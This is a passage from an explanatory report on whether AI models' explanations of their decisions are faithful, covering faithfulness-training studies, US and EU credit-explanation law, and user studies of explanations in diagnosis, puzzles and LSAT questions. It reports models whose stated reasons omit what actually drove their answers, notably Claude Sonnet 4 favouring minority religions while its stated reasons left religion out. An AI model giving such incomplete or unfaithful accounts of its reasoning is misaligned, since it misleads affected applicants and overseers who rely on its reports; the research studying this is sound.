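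Causal bypass could affect a model's reports about its reasons as well as reports about its neurons. Suppose a bank trains its model to report how heavily it weighs income in loan decisions, and the reports are accurate for thousands of ordinary applications. The model might still be inferring the weight from the type of application. To find out, the bank would have to change how heavily the model weighs income and see whether the report changes too. Tang and colleagues chose to study neurons partly because researchers cannot yet alter high-level concepts as precisely.

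### Learning to report or learning the measure

Many of these methods measure the model only once, before training, and use the results as the correct labels throughout, even though training changes the model. The study that rewarded correct mentions did this without measuring how much the models' decisions had changed. Its researchers warn that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the original labels.

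Labels that describe a model's behaviour before training can also test whether it only imitates its training answers. If it does, its explanations should still describe the old behaviour after its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a hint. The labels came from the original model, and the trained model's behaviour changed somewhat despite a penalty for changes. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judgments about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and 63% for explanations of refusals.

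This result is good evidence against pure imitation, but it depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the original model better. With random errors added to the labels, explanations tracked the new behaviour only if at least 70% of the labels were correct. That can't be a general threshold, because the effect also survived when all the labels came from a Llama model that agreed with the original Qwen only 53% of the time, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

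Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer and explanation have a shared internal cause. They swapped internal activity between pairs of questions and measured the effect on both. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This makes causal bypass less likely, at least for the task with hints.

Sun tested more directly whether gains on one measure extend to others, by optimising for one faithfulness test at a time and then applying the rest. One test cuts a chain of thought short and another adds a mistake to it, and both check whether the answer changes. Optimising for the added-mistake test changed the score on the cutting-short test by −0.002, with an uncertainty range from −0.042 to +0.036. Optimising for the cutting-short test did not reliably improve the score even on that test. If a developer reports better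 faithfulness on one test, that is therefore little reason to expect it on another.

Transfer to new material has been better, but it has limits:

| Study | Models | Gains extended to | Gains weak, absent or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | New characters and unplanted preferences | Decisions other than choices between listed attributes (untested) |
| *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | New sets of questions, with correlations up to 0.69 | From random words to users' hints (0.18 for Llama), and the reverse |
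| *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* | Tulu 2 13B | Other formats, such as editing the text instead of naming a word | New tasks, except for a gain of 4 to 7 points when naming words |
| Hase and Potts | gpt-oss and Qwen3, up to 235B | New cues and new sets of questions | Cues that argue against an answer |
| Tang and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.2 1B | Other positions in the text | Other neurons and other layers |
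| Guo and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3 8B | Behaviour learned from other training data | Several kinds of cue at once (untested) |

Models generally apply what they have learned to new questions, but much less reliably to new kinds of influence. When Hase and Potts tested Qwen3 235B, training raised its score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that counted against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a bank can only train its model on the kinds of influence it has thought of.

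Llama's correlation of 0.18 is low but interesting, because learning to mention a stray adverb does not seem likely to teach a model to mention a teacher's opinion. Llama may have partly learned the general rule that an explanation should include whatever changes the answer. Qwen3 8B showed no such effect, and the researchers can't explain the difference.

Larger models may benefit more from faithfulness training. On cues that Hase and Potts had kept out of the training data, Qwen3 4B improved from 35% to 61% and Qwen3 235B from 35% to 70%. However, they saw no transfer between questions with cues and ordinary related questions, and they suggest that faithfulness training may need a wide variety of examples to cover the situations that matter.

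## Do approximate explanations help the people who receive them?

Most of the lists of reasons that researchers have tested are partly right, whether a post-hoc method computed them or a language model wrote them. How useful such a list is depends on what the reader needs it for. A loan applicant may want to fix a problem or complain, a doctor has to decide whether to follow the system's advice, and an engineer wants to predict what the model will do with the next case.

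### The letter after a refusal

For almost half a century, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants short lists of reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her she has a right to them. The regulation, as quoted on BankersOnline, rules out vague answers, such as that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

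The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, gives the details in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the letter has to mention it, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

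The law therefore requires a lender's explanation to be faithful, even if that makes it less plausible. The explanation can be much less useful, because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Most applicants could guess that, but the direction of other factors is harder to guess, as with the daily rates that Gemini marked down for being too low as well as too high.

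The same standard applies when a loan officer decides. The reasons must come from the parts of the file the officer reviewed. If the lender uses both a score and an officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score was borderline and the officer then refused her.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A traditional credit score is the sum of the points a scorecard assigns to each factor, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. To write a rejection letter, the lender picks the factors that lost the applicant the most points and converts them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of credit history".

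The lender needs something to compare her points with, and the CFPB commentary accepts two possibilities. One is the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other is the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and an applicant scores 100:

| | Payment history | Debt | Length of credit history | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
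| Average, applicants who just passed | 60 | 45 | 28 | 18 | 151 |
| Average, all applicants | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 210 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 25 | 13 | 8 | 51 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 45 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 110 |

If the lender gives three reasons, they are debt, length of credit history and time at address under the first comparison, and payment history, debt and length of credit history under the second. Payment history moves from last place to first, and the lender can legally send either letter.

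For a scorecard, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. Each factor's points don't depend on the other factors, so the order in which factors are added doesn't matter, and the shortfalls add up to the gap between the two totals. Lenders were computing a simple form of SHAP decades before it had a name, and they had the same problem of choosing a baseline.

The applicant can't learn from either letter what would get her the loan. If she received the first one and brought all three factors up to the level of people who just passed, she would score 146 and the lender would refuse her again.

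A neural network gives no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one can't subtract points and needs some other method. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it is hard to know what that means for such a model. At least one common choice, SHAP, looks risky because some versions can assign influence to a factor that the model never used, such as a postcode, while the commentary allows only reasons that relate to factors the lender actually scored.

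### What regulators have said about complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) made no exemption for complex algorithms, so a lender may not use a model if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A second circular, in 2023, covered the bureau's sample letter, a checklist reproduced by CustomsMobile with entries such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". It told lenders not to tick the closest box if it did not describe the real reason.

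The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau withdrew 67 documents in all because it now prefers not to issue guidance, and did not dispute their analysis or conclusions. The regulation and its commentary still apply, so a bank that uses a neural network in late 2026 must still give accurate reasons, but without the bureau's guidance on what that involves.

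Other changes affect what an applicant can do with an accurate reason. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a legal update by the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), describes amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral-looking practice because it harms one group more than another. Yet the Federal Reserve warned in November that neutral-looking factors such as rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. A letter that accurately cites an applicant's rental history may still give her few grounds for complaint under the amended rule.

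Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has published AI guidance for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the guidance ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado's law on automated decisions goes further than the federal rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to make further disclosures. The consumer can ask to see the personal data behind the decision, have errors corrected, and request a human review where commercially reasonable. A company that declines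 a review because of cost must support that reason with specific evidence.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitles such a customer to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. If the agency believes the account would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

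The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, whereas the two American methods measure contributions to a score. The applicant who scored 100 would learn more from the European version if it covered combinations of changes as well as single ones.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the person affected considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already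 provide such a right, so data protection law will often apply instead.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date, but the rules that classify credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, according to the timetable as amended in July 2026 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that even after that date, an older system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under data protection law. Article 86 also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device,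 so it gives patients less than it gives borrowers.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

A doctor can reject a diagnosis that an AI system suggests. Explanations are supposed to help people in this position accept good advice and spot bad advice.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heatmaps showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

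The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps highlighted regions that had little to do with the disease, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Yet showing them reduced the loss by only about two points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

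*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no clear difference to their joint performance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for a specialised network.

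| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. In those cases, about 34% of their answers were right both before and after they read the explanation. The study was small.

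### When an explanation did help

Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, one with harder visual puzzles and the other with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose ten items for each so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. A participant's expected accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of correct advice followed) + 0.4 × (share of wrong advice corrected)

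Anyone who simply copied the AI would score 60%. Each row here is a separate group of 20 people:

| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
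| LSAT: answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People without AI were right on only 24.6% of the puzzles, so the advice helped a great deal. The extras added no measurable benefit, since the differences between the groups with AI could be due to chance. People who read Claude's explanations corrected the fewest mistakes, yet they rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5.

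The LSAT result is much better. GPT-5's explanations made people more likely to follow good advice and more likely to reject bad advice. Explanations that merely persuaded people would have made them more likely to follow both. The people who saw GPT-5's explanations were the only LSAT group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question is a short written argument, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against it and see where the explanation goes wrong. A paragraph about shapes is harder to check because the reader has to translate the words back into pictures. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar but caution that the two experiments also used different AI models. The participants were science and engineering students, who may not behave like doctors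 or loan officers.

None of this depended on faithfulness. The experts who wrote the other set of LSAT explanations can't have known how GPT-5 reached its answers, and GPT-5's own explanations may not have described that either. Both sets worked as arguments about the question, which readers could test without knowing anything about the model. A bare list such as "debt, length of credit history" gives a reader much less to test.

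An AI's probabilities for its answers may sometimes be more useful than its reasons. Using the puzzle data, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any of the real puzzle groups, though they calculated this afterwards from answers they already had. The rule would probably have failed on the LSAT, where GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

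### Predicting what the model will do

Engineers and auditors want to know how the model will behave in other cases, so an argument that only shows whether one answer is right is of limited use to them. CW-Net's concepts did help people predict a self-driving car's behaviour, but those concepts feed into the car's decisions by design. The factors a language model lists when it explains itself are not guaranteed to have influenced its answer.

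Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The follow-ups came from seven procedures, such as swapping "all" for "some" or adding a relevant fact.

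With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Each round had 700 predictions, so the accuracy gain was 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but for people, the evidence that explanations increased confidence is much stronger than the evidence that they improved accuracy.

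The participants' notes show that an explanation helped when it included a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. One participant read that free school lunches go to eligible students and used this to work out GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Vivid details misled participants when they had no bearing on the follow-up. Another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

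Language models benefited far more from the same kind of explanation. When two models of different ability made the predictions instead, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Explanations also made them less likely to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer.

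When an explanation helps one model predict another's behaviour, that is poor evidence that it would help a person do the same. Models that read GPT-5.2's explanations achieved 35% of the possible gain in accuracy, while the people in this study achieved about 5% by the same formula. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the questions and the explaining models were different. But on the items that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would match 50% on yes-or-no answers.

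### How rarely anyone checks

Research on explainable AI rarely tests explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 mentioned some kind of test or feedback involving people in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation on people.

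The true share is probably higher, because a paper can include a small user study that isn't mentioned in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, a fifth of which included user tests of their methods. They argue that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include evidence from users. The search also left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English.

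Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned testing with people, 109 had not done any. The tests in the other 128 were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was obviously bad. Ratings like these are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, because the puzzle-solvers who caught only 16% of the AI's mistakes would have rated Claude's explanations highly.

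### What an imperfect list has to get right

Errors that make a list useless for one purpose may hardly matter for another. If the reader wants to check the facts, the order of the reasons is unimportant. An applicant whose letter cites unpaid debts knows whether she has any, and if they belong to someone with the same name, she can get the record corrected. At worst, a wrong entry leads her to check something that did not affect the outcome.

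To act on a list of reasons, the applicant also needs to know which way each factor should move, how far, and whether one change is enough. Neither American method provides this, but a lender could, because it has the model. Before sending a letter with four reasons, it could test changes to those factors one at a time and in every combination, which takes 15 runs, and see which versions of the application pass. The letter could then tell her which improvements would have led to approval. That statement would be exactly true even if the ranking behind it was rough. The same improvements might not lead to approval next year, since the lender may have retrained the model by then.

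For someone who wants to contest a decision, the dangerous error in an explanation is an omission. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured members of minority religions, but an applicant it refused would have found nothing wrong with its stated reasons, which left religion out. A right to human review does not solve this if the reviewer sees the same list and also finds it reasonable. The reviewer would need to be able to run the model again with the suspect fact changed.
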